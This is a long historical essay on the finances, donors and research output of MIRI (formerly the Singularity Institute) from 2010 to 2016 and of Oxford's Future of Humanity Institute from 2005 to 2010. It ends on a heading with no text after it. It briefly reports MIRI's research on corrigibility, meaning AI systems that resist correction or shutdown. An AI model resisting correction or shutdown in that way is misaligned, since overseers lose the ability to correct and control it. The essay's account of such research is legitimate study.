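GiveWell asks whether a charity has "room for more funding", meaning whether additional donations would let it do more good than it would do anyway. A charity can do excellent work and still lack this room if its current donors already pay for everything it is ready to do, because further donations would go unspent.

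Karnofsky had followed the institute since at least June 2010. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, he added that the arguments he had heard for charities of this kind seemed to apply regardless of their staff and plans. He preferred projects with some effect in the short or medium term, because their results could prove them wrong.

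In February 2011 he asked the staff whether much more money would lead to much more activity. They told him that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they wanted a small surplus in case they met someone worth hiring, and were thinking about better living and working space. They said a project to build a friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but they did not yet have the groundwork or the team. The staff had a reason to ask for money, since he could have sent them new donors, so their answer is strong evidence that money was not the institute's main constraint in early 2011. The large surplus of 2010 also supports this conclusion.

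By January 2012 the staff had implied to Karnofsky that they did have room for more funding, but he said they had shown no interest in giving details. That May he published his full critique on LessWrong. He thought withholding donations was probably better for the institute's mission than giving, though he accepted that it should have some funding. He suggested that donors who cared about human extinction could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out later on the donor's advice. If the fund had "existential risk" in its name, anyone thinking of starting a better organisation would know the money was there, and the institute would have a reason to improve.

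Karnofsky also thought the institute's theory of AI might make a catastrophe more likely. He objected that the theory assumed advanced AI would act on its own goals, when programmers could instead build tools that only calculate and display answers. If he was right, extra money could do harm even in a well-run organisation. Yudkowsky replied that "tool" AI had hidden dangers too, and that making either kind safe would require the same experts.

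In July 2012, Muehlhauser pointed out that the charity holding a donor-advised fund does not have to follow the donor's wishes. He thought reforming the institute would be easier than building a new one, because it already had supporters, staff and hard-won experience. He said it was improving quickly and had a list of projects it could carry out with more money.

Later events partly support Muehlhauser. The institute spent everything it raised in 2012 apart from the proceeds of the sale, so it no longer lacked uses for money. It also reformed without the shock of losing its donors, who gave more in 2012 than in either of the previous two years. But Karnofsky wanted evidence that the spending would achieve something, not only that the institute could spend more.

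### The record

Karnofsky thought the institute had achieved little relative to its ambitions. He thought it published little per person, and that the core staff spent most of their time on LessWrong, rationality training and popular books instead of AI or theory. He did not see it committing to any clear measures by which to be judged. He also questioned what its best-known supporters had been paying for. After watching Thiel and Kurzweil speak, he thought both disagreed with the institute's main ideas and might support it because of the Summit or a general interest in ambitious technology.

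Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He agreed that the institute had few impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them, though he noted that the leading AI textbook discussed its researchers' work. He defended the movement-building by arguing that serious research would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of very able mathematicians, and that the institute had to attract both before it could form a team. Yudkowsky said more bluntly that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, and suggested that anyone not convinced by his writings that he could pick good mathematical problems should probably fund CFAR instead.

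They also disagreed about which charities to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser chose other groups trying to reduce the danger from AI, of which there were hardly any besides FHI, while Karnofsky chose every charity that asked for donations. Karnofsky also argued that an organisation with a broad mission like building a community gives donors less to check, so it needs a more impressive record to earn their trust. He had enjoyed the Summit and Yudkowsky's essays, but did not think they were enough.

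In their 2011 conversation, Karnofsky had suggested that the institute prove itself by developing and selling something harmless, such as a speech recognition or translation program. He said its staff should be able to do this if they really had unusual insight into AI. They answered that releasing knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous, and in 2012 Muehlhauser added that commercial products would mostly be a distraction. They did not mention cost. Deep learning would soon transform both speech recognition and translation. A small group probably couldn't have competed with large companies in these fields, but working on either would have brought the institute closer to the new methods.

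The sale of the Summit and the separation of CFAR addressed Karnofsky's complaint about activities far from the institute's mission. In November 2012 the institute began its turn to mathematical research with a week-long workshop on logic and probability. Karnofsky continued to doubt the value of that research. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), held that October, he was still asking the leaders who was doing what. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, but its technical advisers still had serious reservations.

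### Looking after the money

The 2009 theft, which cost the institute more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget, also troubled Karnofsky. He thought a theft on that scale showed a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public statement about what had happened.

Yudkowsky said the board reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so. He said it did this partly because it owed donors honesty and partly because such thieves often go on to rob other charities. By 2012 the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people regularly checked them. Muehlhauser credited Willey Labenz with this change.

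Some donors also wanted an outside audit. Muehlhauser answered that the institute first had to hire a bookkeeper to put its records in order, which also cost money. He was interviewing candidates, and he promised to honour any gift earmarked for an audit. Yudkowsky said that the IRS expected audits only from charities receiving $2 million a year, but a threshold at that level comes from California law.

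The outside reviews that began with the 2012 accounts partly addressed Karnofsky's objection. Full audits began only in 2016, the first year MIRI's revenue passed $2 million.

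## MIRI, 2013 to 2015, as a research-only institute

After it sold the Summit and CFAR became independent, MIRI could concentrate on research. In 2013 it took in $1,722,383 and spent $702,093, just over half of its 2012 budget. For the next two years it had more money than it was ready to use.

### The accounts

ProPublica lists the totals for all three years.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
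| Contributions | $1,329,419 | $1,237,556 | $1,584,114 |
| Gain or loss on sales of assets | $365,806 | –$129,329 | $4,040 |
| Other revenue | $27,158 | $19,618 | $71,203 |
| Total revenue | $1,722,383 | $1,127,845 | $1,659,357 |
| Expenses | $702,093 | $947,787 | $1,652,563 |
| Result | $1,020,290 | $180,058 | $6,794 |
| Net assets at year end | $1,778,189 | $2,186,119 | $2,256,838 |
| Reserves, in years of that year's spending | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

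At the end of 2013, MIRI could have kept going for two and a half years without another donation. Two windfalls made up almost nine-tenths of that year's surplus, which would otherwise have been $128,168. Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems, gave $526,316. MIRI also made $365,806 on sales of assets, which was either a further payment for the Summit or a profit on investments.

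MIRI saved the money mainly because it had few researchers to spend it on. In MIRI's review of 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, wrote that the institute had begun the year with several open problems and very few people available to work on them. It had one full-time technical researcher. He added that McCaleb's gift had let the research programme move faster than he had planned. In April 2014 MIRI hired two research fellows, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Savings also made it safer to offer someone a job, because by the end of 2013 MIRI could nearly promise that a salary would still be there in three years, which it could not have done in 2007 as the Singularity Institute.

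MIRI's reserves then fell relative to its spending. The $1,778,189 it held at the end of 2013 would have covered less than two years of spending at the 2014 rate and about thirteen months at the 2015 rate. In December 2015 MIRI (2015) estimated that it had twelve months of runway from 1 January 2016. That is shorter than the 1.4 years in the table because MIRI was planning a bigger budget and donors had restricted the use of $426,798 of the reserves.

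### Where the money went

The returns for 2014 and 2015 break spending down line by line. The table combines some of the smaller lines.

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay, payroll taxes and benefits | $496,830 | $730,162 |
| Contractors and other outside services | $112,487 | $201,956 |
| Legal fees | $107,971 | $171,459 |
| Rent and other occupancy costs | $70,723 | $69,204 |
| Office expenses | $40,136 | $53,066 |
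| Restricted gifts returned to donors | $23,071 | – |
| Conferences and meetings | $21,066 | $309,926 |
| Grants to other organisations | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Information technology | $10,912 | $20,420 |
| Travel | $9,694 | $36,191 |
| Everything else | $34,897 | $40,179 |
| Total | $947,787 | $1,652,563 |

MIRI had eight employees in 2014, according to the copy of its tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes charities' filings. The form counts everyone on the payroll at any time in the year, so fewer than eight people may have worked there at once. Yudkowsky earned $103,120 and Muehlhauser $67,000, before benefits. The other employees' wages totaled $253,532.

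MIRI's legal fees came to more than Yudkowsky's salary in 2014 and rose by more than half the next year, but MIRI did not explain them in either of its annual reviews. In 2014 it spent a little over 1 per cent of its budget on information technology, about a tenth of what it spent on legal fees. Its researchers worked on mathematics and needed very little computing power.

MIRI recorded $418,511 of its 2014 spending under programmes, $480,755 under management and $48,521 under fundraising. Much of the gap between programmes and management comes from how MIRI classified its costs. It put all the legal fees, all the staff benefits and 99 per cent of the rent under management, although researchers also received benefits and used the offices. About 59 per cent of pay went to programme work. If MIRI had divided benefits, rent and office expenses in the same proportion, programmes would have accounted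 for about $495,000, or 52 per cent of the total. That share is still low, mainly because of the legal fees.

Some of the programme money went to things other than research. It paid for *Smarter Than Us*, a short popular book on AI risk, and a $20,000 grant to CFAR, and it included the $23,071 in restricted gifts that MIRI returned.

MIRI's spending rose by $704,776 in 2015. Conferences and meetings accounted for 41 per cent of the increase and staff costs for a third. The number of employees rose to 13, though this includes Muehlhauser, who left in June for a research position at Open Philanthropy. Soares succeeded him. MIRI now classed 59 per cent of its spending as programme spending.

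Appointment dates give a rough idea of how much research time these budgets bought. In 2014 Yudkowsky worked the full year and Fallenstein and Soares worked nine months each, for a total of two and a half person-years. That is probably too high, because Yudkowsky was still writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that brought MIRI many supporters. In 2015 the research fellows supplied about four person-years. MIRI therefore spent roughly $400,000 per person-year of core research in both years, several times a researcher's salary. The money beyond salaries paid for managers, outside collaborators and events, some of which helped MIRI find new researchers.

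### From cash to accrual

MIRI switched from cash to accrual accounting in 2014. A switch like this can leave some income out of every year's accounts. If a donor firmly promised $10,000 in December 2013 and paid it in January 2014, the gift would not count in 2013 under cash accounting, because the money had not arrived, or in 2014 under accrual accounting, because it had been promised the year before. US tax rules correct for this with a catch-up sum called a section 481(a) adjustment. MIRI's was $663,840, which it had to spread over four years at $165,960 a year.

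The adjustment makes MIRI's reserves look smaller than they were. At the end of 2014, MIRI had counted only the first instalment in its net assets. It listed the other $497,880 as deferred revenue, which is a liability, although it did not owe that money to anyone. The figures below include the deferred instalments.

| End of year | Net assets as filed | With the rest of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
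| 2013 | $1,778,189 | $2,442,029 |
| 2014 | $2,186,119 | $2,683,999 |
| 2015 | $2,256,838 | $2,588,758 |

On this basis, MIRI ended 2013 with enough money for about three and a half years of spending, and its reserves fell by $95,241 in 2015 instead of rising by $70,719. The fall came from a $106,310 drop in the value of its investments, while its operating budget almost exactly balanced.

In these returns, MIRI also recorded $14,316 in 2014 and $4,275 in 2015 as a "recovered loss from settlement". Both amounts probably relate to the 2009 theft.

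The change also affects comparisons with 2013. MIRI's return for that year shows $1,329,419 in contributions, but its later returns give $1,617,844. The higher figure fits better with Muehlhauser's statement that fundraising, excluding McCaleb's gifts, grew slightly from 2013 to 2014, because it implies growth of about 4 per cent rather than the 41 per cent implied by the lower figure.

### Two totals for 2015

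MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) put grants and contributions for 2015 at about $1.3 million, but the tax return filed ten months later shows $1,584,114. Malo Bourgon (2016), by then MIRI's chief operating officer, gave a nearly identical figure of $1,584,109 in *2015 in review*, and his breakdown shows where the extra money came from.

| | MIRI, January 2016 | Bourgon, July 2016 |
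|---|---|---|
| Summer fundraiser | About $630,000 | $632,011 |
| Winter fundraiser | $351,298 | $328,148 |
| Future of Life Institute grants | About $170,000 | $166,943 |
| One anonymous donor | – | $219,000 |
| Other | About $150,000 | $238,007 |
| Total | About $1.3 million | $1,584,109 |

The anonymous gift probably explains most of the gap. MIRI's balance sheet for the end of 2015, in the return on Siviq, includes an unpaid pledge of exactly $219,000, which counted as 2015 income under accrual accounting. If the January post left it out, as seems likely, the pledge accounts for a little over three-quarters of the gap. Corrections may explain the remaining $64,000 or so, since both of MIRI's annual reviews mention fixing old errors in the contributions data.

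The catch-up adjustment explains none of the gap, because MIRI added the 2015 instalment directly to its net assets and did not count it as a contribution.

Contributions grew by 28 per cent in 2015. Without the anonymous donor they would have grown by only 10 per cent, and without the Future of Life Institute's grants as well, they would have fallen by 3 per cent. Peter Thiel, whose foundation had given about $250,000 in 2014 including matching money, stopped giving in 2015, so new donors had to make up for that loss before contributions could grow.

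### The large donors

McCaleb's 2013 gift made up 40 per cent of the contributions on that year's return. In 2014 he gave another $104,822 in Ripple's cryptocurrency, which MIRI later sold. The 2013 gift was probably in cryptocurrency too, since MIRI began 2014 with $512,105 in an investment category it later used for bitcoin. It ended the year with $13,996 in that category.

If so, the gifts brought in less than their recorded value. In 2014 MIRI sold assets for $871,600 that it had on its books at $1,000,929, a loss of $129,329. Its other investments made about $97,000 in gains and income that year, so the loss almost certainly came from cryptocurrency.

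McCaleb explained his support in a short post reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI Matters and Other MIRI News*. He cited an open letter about AI from leading scientists and a broad expectation among researchers that machines would outperform people at most mental tasks within the century. These were general reasons to worry about AI, and by 2015 such worry was no longer eccentric.

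In the summer of 2014, Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Richard Schwall together put up $200,000 to match other people's gifts. The drive raised about $400,000, including their money. Evans, a co-founder of the company Linc Global, also chaired MIRI's board in 2014 and 2015. Schwall had founded a funding group called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens.

Loren Merritt, a programmer who developed the x264 video encoder, was another major supporter, but it is hard to say how much he gave in these years. MIRI's November 2021 list of top contributors shows $750,000 for him. The list doesn't date his gifts, and the total may include later ones and other donors' matching money, so it is an upper limit on what he gave up to 2015. The same uncertainty applies to the list's totals for Tallinn ($1,085,447), Evans ($564,197) and Schwall ($473,730). McCaleb's total can be checked, and $631,138 of his $773,137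 came in 2013 and 2014.

MIRI's tax returns give a better measure of its dependence on large donors. Under the public support test described earlier, a charity must add up whatever each large donor gave above 2 per cent of its total support over five years. For 2011 to 2015, MIRI's limit was about $142,000 per donor, and its donors exceeded it by $2,011,664 in all. The number of donors above the limit isn't public. If there were four, they gave about $2.6 million in total, and if there were seven, about $3 million. That is between 42 and 49 per cent of all contributions over the five years, so MIRI depended clearly less on a few donors than in 2007, when three had probably given three-quarters.

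### The smaller donors

Most of the others gave during fundraising drives. One drive was SV Gives, a one-day event for Silicon Valley charities in 2014. MIRI raised about $175,000 that day, including about $63,000 in prizes and matching money from donors who would not normally have supported it. Many people gave small sums, and the number of new donors jumped that year and fell back in 2015.

In summer 2015, MIRI tried a fundraiser without matching. Instead, it published several funding targets and described what it would do on reaching each one. Donors met the first two. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, reported a total of $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each, which beat MIRI's previous record by more than $200,000. Many more people than before gave between $5,000 and $50,000.

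This result suggests that matching mattered less than charities tend to assume. The evidence is weak, though, because 2015 was an unusual year. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014 and become a bestseller, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about AI in the press. A drive with matching might have raised even more.

The winter drive, also without matching, raised $351,298 from 175 donors by MIRI's first count. At least $137,023 more came during the year through Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group started by professional poker players, and its parent foundation.

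### Hiring and workshops

To recruit researchers, MIRI first tried to interest mathematicians and computer scientists in its problems, then invited the most promising of them to a workshop, and finally offered a few of them work. For the first step, it launched MIRIx in 2014, a programme that paid for local groups to meet and study its research. By early 2015 MIRIx had 14 active groups, and around 85 people had attended at least one meeting. MIRI also published a reading guide, and a technical agenda that set out its open problems.

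MIRI ran only one research workshop in 2014, to give staff time to write up earlier results. Muehlhauser admitted that the research programme had grown less than he wanted that year. He blamed a lack of staff to start new recruiting projects, and said that MIRI had deliberately put recruiting ahead of fundraising. With more than two years of reserves, it could afford to do so. This also shows that MIRI was held back in 2014 by a lack of people who could find and manage researchers, rather than a lack of money. More donations would have helped only after it had hired those people.

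The 2015 budget eased this limit. MIRI held six summer workshops and six research retreats, sponsored a three-week summer fellows programme, and paid for 36 MIRIx events. Conference spending rose from $21,066 to $309,926, mostly because of these activities.

The workshops did help MIRI recruit researchers. Scott Garrabrant attended one, became a paid research associate and joined the staff in December 2015. Patrick LaVictoire had joined in March, Jessica Taylor in August and Andrew Critch in September. These four, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein were MIRI's six full-time researchers in January 2016. Soares had moved from research to management.

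MIRI also began to pay people who stayed at other institutions. Its research associates had mostly been unpaid until it made the role a paid position after the summer drive in 2015. Seven people made significant contributions as associates that year, including Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Outside researchers were a cheap way to expand, since MIRI didn't have to find them desks or persuade them to move to Berkeley. MIRI gained another link to academia in 2015 when Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, became an adviser. It gave $20,000 to the University of California for his research.

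### What the researchers produced

MIRI counted 10 technical papers and reports in 2013, 14 in 2014 and 14 in 2015. These counts are generous, since seven of the 2013 items were very short reports written straight after a December workshop, and one of the 2014 items was a series of blog posts.

Most of the work belonged to a programme that MIRI later called Agent Foundations. MIRI wanted to understand mathematically how an ideal AI system should reason and make decisions, before anyone knew how to build one. Bourgon reviewed each part of the programme and compared the year's progress with MIRI's expectations.

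The best results in 2015 concerned logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, but a real machine may have a program's code and lack the time to work out what it will print. MIRI wanted rules for assigning probabilities in such cases, and identified two requirements. First, probabilities should respect known logical relations. If a program cannot print both 3 and 7, the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to no more than 1. Second, probabilities should follow observed patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of pi should come to expect 3 and 8 equally often, even without a proof. By early 2016 the researchers had an algorithm for each requirement, but the two methods seemed incompatible. Bourgon thought that splitting the problem in two was probably the most important advance of the year.

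A related result concerned agents that reason about each other. If an agent tries to predict an equally powerful agent that is also predicting it, the reasoning can become circular and end in paradox. Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano described a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about such agents without contradicting itself. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then used it to solve the "grain of truth" problem, a long-standing question in game theory about whether players can learn to predict one another when each must treat the other's actual strategy as possible.

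MIRI made the progress it had expected on self-trust. A program that plans to replace itself with an improved version needs some reason to rely on the new version's proofs. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, is an obstacle because it implies that a consistent formal system cannot generally prove that everything it proves is true. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on this problem in HOL, a computer program for checking proofs. They showed how to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, as long as the systems cannot keep passing a task along forever. The result was a partial solution, and the work was the closest MIRI came to working software.

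Progress in decision theory was also modest. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited time and memory. He used it to show that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without being open to exploitation. Self-interest normally leads both sides to betray each other in that game.

MIRI did worse on corrigibility, the problem of building a system that doesn't resist when its operators try to correct it or switch it off. This work was a mid-level priority in 2015 and yielded only small results. Bourgon suggested that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought, or that it might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty. How to give an AI system the right goals was a low priority, and MIRI made little progress on it, as it had expected.

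None of this work involved training a neural network. With reserves above $2 million at the end of 2014, MIRI could have employed a machine learning engineer for several years, if it had found one willing to join. It chose not to because its researchers believed the theory had to come first. In its December 2015 appeal, MIRI still described its work as answering basic theoretical questions, and said that AI smarter than people might be 50 years or more away. On that timescale, advances in deep learning would have seemed less urgent.

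### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research when deciding whether to fund the institute. It had found the work "especially difficult to evaluate" and set up a longer process than usual. MIRI chose what it considered five of its best papers and results from 2015 and 2016, all from the Agent Foundations programme. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers then reviewed and discussed them.

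Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" after the review, but gave MIRI $500,000 for other reasons. Some of the advisers thought that solving the problems in MIRI's agenda could help reduce the risks from advanced AI. But if deep learning soon led to very powerful systems, theorems about idealised reasoners might have little relevance to the machines people built.

MIRI picked the papers, so the reservations are hard to blame on a poor sample. But a review of five technical papers would give MIRI no credit for training researchers or helping to make the subject respectable, which the money had also paid for. Open Philanthropy was also not a complete outsider, because Muehlhauser had worked there since 2015. MIRI's staff also read the funder's account before publication.

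MIRI had already conceded some of the criticism. Bourgon wrote in July 2016 that its new machine learning agenda would give more attention to choosing AI systems' goals and to making the systems tolerate their designers' errors. He rated MIRI's efforts to publish in leading venues as "moderate (but not great) progress". But he did not give up the older programme, and was happy with its output overall.

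Later that year, *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* directed donors to favourable evaluations by Daniel Dewey, Nick Beckstead, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin. Dewey and Beckstead both worked for Open Philanthropy, which had expressed the reservations, so opinion there was divided. MIRI's fundraiser had fallen $160,000 short of its target. Donors made up the difference in November and December, but MIRI said it was still short of money for hiring.

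## The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2010, on a university benefaction

FHI started with a promise of several years' money, which the Singularity Institute didn't have in these years. The award was worth about £200,000 a year, enough for a small group of philosophers. FHI needed grants and private gifts to pay for anything more, and some of the grants were for work that had little to do with AI.

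### James Martin's gift

James Martin gave Oxford money to found the Martin School, which passed part of it on to FHI. The first award ran for three years, and the School then extended it several times. Sandberg puts the total at £1.3 million (about $2.2 million) between 2006 and 2012. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) dates the support from 2005, so Sandberg may have started his count with the first full year.

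Martin believed that the present century would decide whether humanity thrived or failed, and he spoke up for FHI when he visited Oxford. The School wanted FHI to look out for long-term problems that its more specialised institutes might miss, and to produce research that could influence policy. Neither request limited FHI to a particular subject, so this money was probably the least restricted large sum it had.

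FHI received a small share of Martin's donations. According to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki page, Martin offered the School another $50 million in March 2009 if other donors would match it, and they did. FHI's whole award, over about seven years, equalled about 2 per cent of the $100 million this raised.

### How many researchers it could employ

If the School paid the £1.3 million evenly, FHI received about £186,000 a year over seven calendar years, or about £217,000 a year over six.

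A European fellowship shows roughly what a researcher cost. *Enhancement Ethics*, a record of the grant, puts it at €161,225. Up2Europe's *Ethical aspects of human enhancement and the ownership of biological material* gives its dates as September 2008 to August 2010, and its host as Julian Savulescu, director of the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The centre shared offices with FHI, so the two probably had similar costs. The fellowship comes to about €80,600 a year, or £70,000 at the exchange rates of the time. In 2011 Carl Shulman, who wrote several of the Singularity Institute's papers, put a two-year research post at FHI at about $200,000, which is £62,500 a year.

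The table adds two rougher figures, one for salary and employer's contributions alone and one for the full economic cost.

| Basis of the cost | Cost of one researcher for a year | Researchers on £186,000 | Researchers on £217,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary and employer's contributions | About £40,000 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Shulman's estimate | £62,500 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| European fellowship | £70,000 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
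| Full economic cost | About £90,000 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The award could therefore pay for about three researchers, but only if it did not also cover a director and an administrator. Sandberg says FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, so it needed other income almost from the start.

The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* has the following appointments:

| Fellow | Joined | Subject |
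|---|---|---|
| Anders Sandberg | January 2006 | Cognitive enhancement, among others |
| Rebecca Roache | 2006 | Ethics of human enhancement and new technology |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | December 2006, left October 2008 | Decisions under risk and uncertainty |
| Nicholas Shackel | December 2006 | Theoretical ethics |
| Eric Mandelbaum | June 2010, left July 2011 | Cognitive science and philosophy |

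Going by these dates, FHI had four fellows at the end of 2006, one more than Sandberg counts. One of them may have worked part-time or been paid from elsewhere. None of the five held a post mainly about AI.

### The ENHANCE project

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. It dealt with human enhancement, the use of medical technology to improve healthy people. For example, a drug for a memory disorder might also help a healthy student pass an exam. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, ENHANCE covered the enhancement of thinking, mood, sporting performance and length of life. The University of Bristol coordinated the project, and FHI and the Uehiro Centre took on cognitive enhancement. *EU ENHANCE project* (March 2006), a blog post, describes FHI's special assignment as the ethics of cognitive enhancement.

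The partners had promised the EU that they would document the science, assess it from a philosophical and social point of view, help policymakers, and improve public understanding. To do this they planned literature reviews, workshops, a conference, academic and popular articles, and a website. Sandberg set up the website in March 2006 and helped run workshops in May 2006 and March 2007, which was a lot of organising for a group of three or four.

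Oxford's share of the project's budget is uncertain. If it paid for one researcher for two years at the cost of the later fellowship, it was about €160,000.

The EU had asked for this research in a call for proposals that named the enhancement of human mental and physical capacities as a topic, and a few years later it paid for the fellowship on the same subject. Philosophers could find grants to apply for if they wanted to study enhancement, but probably not if they wanted to study superintelligent machines.

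Still, ENHANCE fit FHI's own agenda. In his speech at FHI's opening, Bostrom had named human enhancement as one of its three lines of work, along with global catastrophic risks and better methods for thinking about large questions. Some of FHI's best-known early work was on enhancement. In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, asked whether people who think it would be bad to make humans more intelligent would want to make them less intelligent instead. They argued that someone who objects to both changes should explain why the present level is best, and that anyone who can't may just be attached to the way things are.

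### Chasing academic funding

Bostrom wrote the comment about chasing "academic funding pots" that Sandberg reprints. He posted it on LessWrong in 2011, in a discussion about how much an extra dollar could do to make AI safer. Another reader had argued that only Bostrom and Sandberg, and perhaps Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, seemed to work on the risks of AI, and expected much less than half of any new money to go to the subject.

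Bostrom blamed FHI's less relevant research on a lack of unrestricted money and guaranteed future income. Donors who withheld money because of that research would keep FHI dependent on academic grants.

He was asked what fraction of an unrestricted dollar would pay for research that a supporter of the Singularity Institute would value. He said a high fraction would, but that it also depended on whom FHI could recruit. FHI might have to choose between a weaker candidate who already worked on the subject and a stronger one who might switch to another subject.

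Shulman thought this was a serious problem. He guessed that FHI had to hire two or three people to get one as useful as Sandberg or Ord, and said that some of its past hires had done essentially no work relevant to human extinction. At $200,000 for a two-year post, finding each such researcher would have cost $400,000 to $600,000, or between one and two years of the Martin School's money. This overstates the cost a little, since the other hires did some useful work. He added that donors could avoid part of the problem by paying for a post specifically on machine intelligence.

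Bostrom expected that, with unrestricted money, he would choose research close to what a typical Singularity Institute supporter would want. In 2011 few of those supporters were asking for work on neural networks. More unrestricted money would probably have led FHI to work on AI sooner, but there is little reason to think that work would have included machine learning.

### The budget of 2008–2009

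FHI's annual report for October 2008 to September 2009 has the best figures for a single year. It attributes about half of FHI's budget to the Martin School and about half to philanthropists, and lists the year's donations. The table is based on an assumed equal split between the two sources.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Martin School | About £231,000 |
| Largest private donor | £161,308 |
| Bright Horizons Foundation | £46,072 |
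| Two other philanthropists | £22,827 |
| Smaller donations | £780 |
| Total | About £462,000 |

That is a little over $700,000, so FHI had slightly more money than the Singularity Institute, which took in about $627,000 in 2009. FHI also depended heavily on one anonymous philanthropist, who gave 70 per cent of the donations and more than a third of the whole budget.

At £70,000 each, £462,000 would have paid for six or seven researchers. Yet in its achievement report for 2008 to 2010, FHI complained of being short of staff. Roache had been on maternity leave for a year, Mandelbaum had only just arrived, and Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff for half of the two years.

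Bostrom's salary, administration, events and overheads must have accounted for some of the difference. FHI may also have saved some of the donations. A university group that cannot count on next year's gifts needs the full cost of a two-year post in hand, perhaps £125,000 to £140,000, before it can safely advertise one. Recruitment then takes months. More than 170 people applied for Mandelbaum's post, so FHI had no shortage of philosophers who wanted to work there.

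Sandberg calls these years "a funding-constrained period", and the figures for 2006 and 2007 support this. By 2009 the Future of Humanity Institute was limited less by the amount of money than by how uncertain that money was and how long it took to fill a post. The Singularity Institute was in a similar position in 2010, when it had a large surplus.

### What FHI produced

FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations among its publications from November 2005 to July 2007. Another 32 papers were in preparation. The Martin School provided between £325,000 and £380,000 for those 21 months, or about £4,000 for each of the 88 papers, articles, chapters and books. The true cost was higher because ENHANCE and private donors also paid for some of the work.

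These totals need some caution. Bostrom and the fellows together worked about six person-years in the period, so 40 papers would mean between six and seven journal papers per person-year. Few philosophers publish that much, so some of the papers must have come from unpaid associates or from work that began before FHI existed. One early one-page paper, by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, appeared in *Nature* in December 2005, only weeks into the period.

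That page also shows FHI's interest in method. The Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years is by itself weak evidence that disasters able to destroy it are rare, because nobody could have observed any other outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's age relative to other planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years.

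Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later studied a related problem in "Probing the Improbable", which is how to judge a very small risk when the argument behind the estimate may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is wrong, and in that case the real danger is one in ten thousand, the possible error alone adds a risk of one in ten million. That is a hundred times the figure they calculated, so the quality of the argument matters more than its result.

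For 2008 to 2010, FHI highlighted 22 journal articles and three books, and reported 34 book chapters and 95 invited lectures and conference presentations. Only one of the three books was new, since FHI counted the hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement* separately and included a paperback of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, first published in 2002. Around the start of 2011, Google Scholar showed 59 citations of the 22 articles. "Cognitive Enhancement", by Bostrom and Sandberg, had 39 of them, partly because a draft had been online since 2006. The EU had funded FHI's work on that subject.

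Even so, FHI did far better by academic standards than the Singularity Institute, whose 15 papers from the same years had one citation in total. FHI had to produce work that other academics would recognise, and it did. The Singularity Institute put most of its effort into essays that journals would not have published, though these may have influenced more people.

### The conference and the brain emulation roadmap

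Global catastrophic risk was the subject of one of FHI's four research programmes, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. FHI held a conference on it in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. AI was one of several topics, and Yudkowsky was among the speakers. The day after the conference, the diplomat Crispin Tickell's Policy Foresight Programme held a workshop with FHI for policymakers. Tickell (2008) wrote it up in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*.

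At the conference, FHI asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their median estimate for human extinction through superintelligent AI was 5 per cent, matched only by their estimate for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes are likely to be more worried about them than most. But it shows that people around FHI already ranked AI among the greatest dangers when FHI had no post devoted to it.

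FHI's largest technical work of the period was *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 130-page report by Sandberg and Bostrom that came out of a two-day workshop in May 2007. To emulate a brain, scientists would slice and scan a preserved one in great detail, use software to reconstruct its cells and their connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. If the simulation were accurate enough, it should behave like the original person. The *Roadmap* examined what each step would require of microscopes, software and computers.

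An emulated brain would be a form of machine intelligence, and the roadmap required more knowledge of computing than most of FHI's work. But the roadmap had little in common with deep learning. Emulation would copy a particular brain cell by cell, while a deep network learns from data and resembles a brain only loosely.

### How much of it concerned AI

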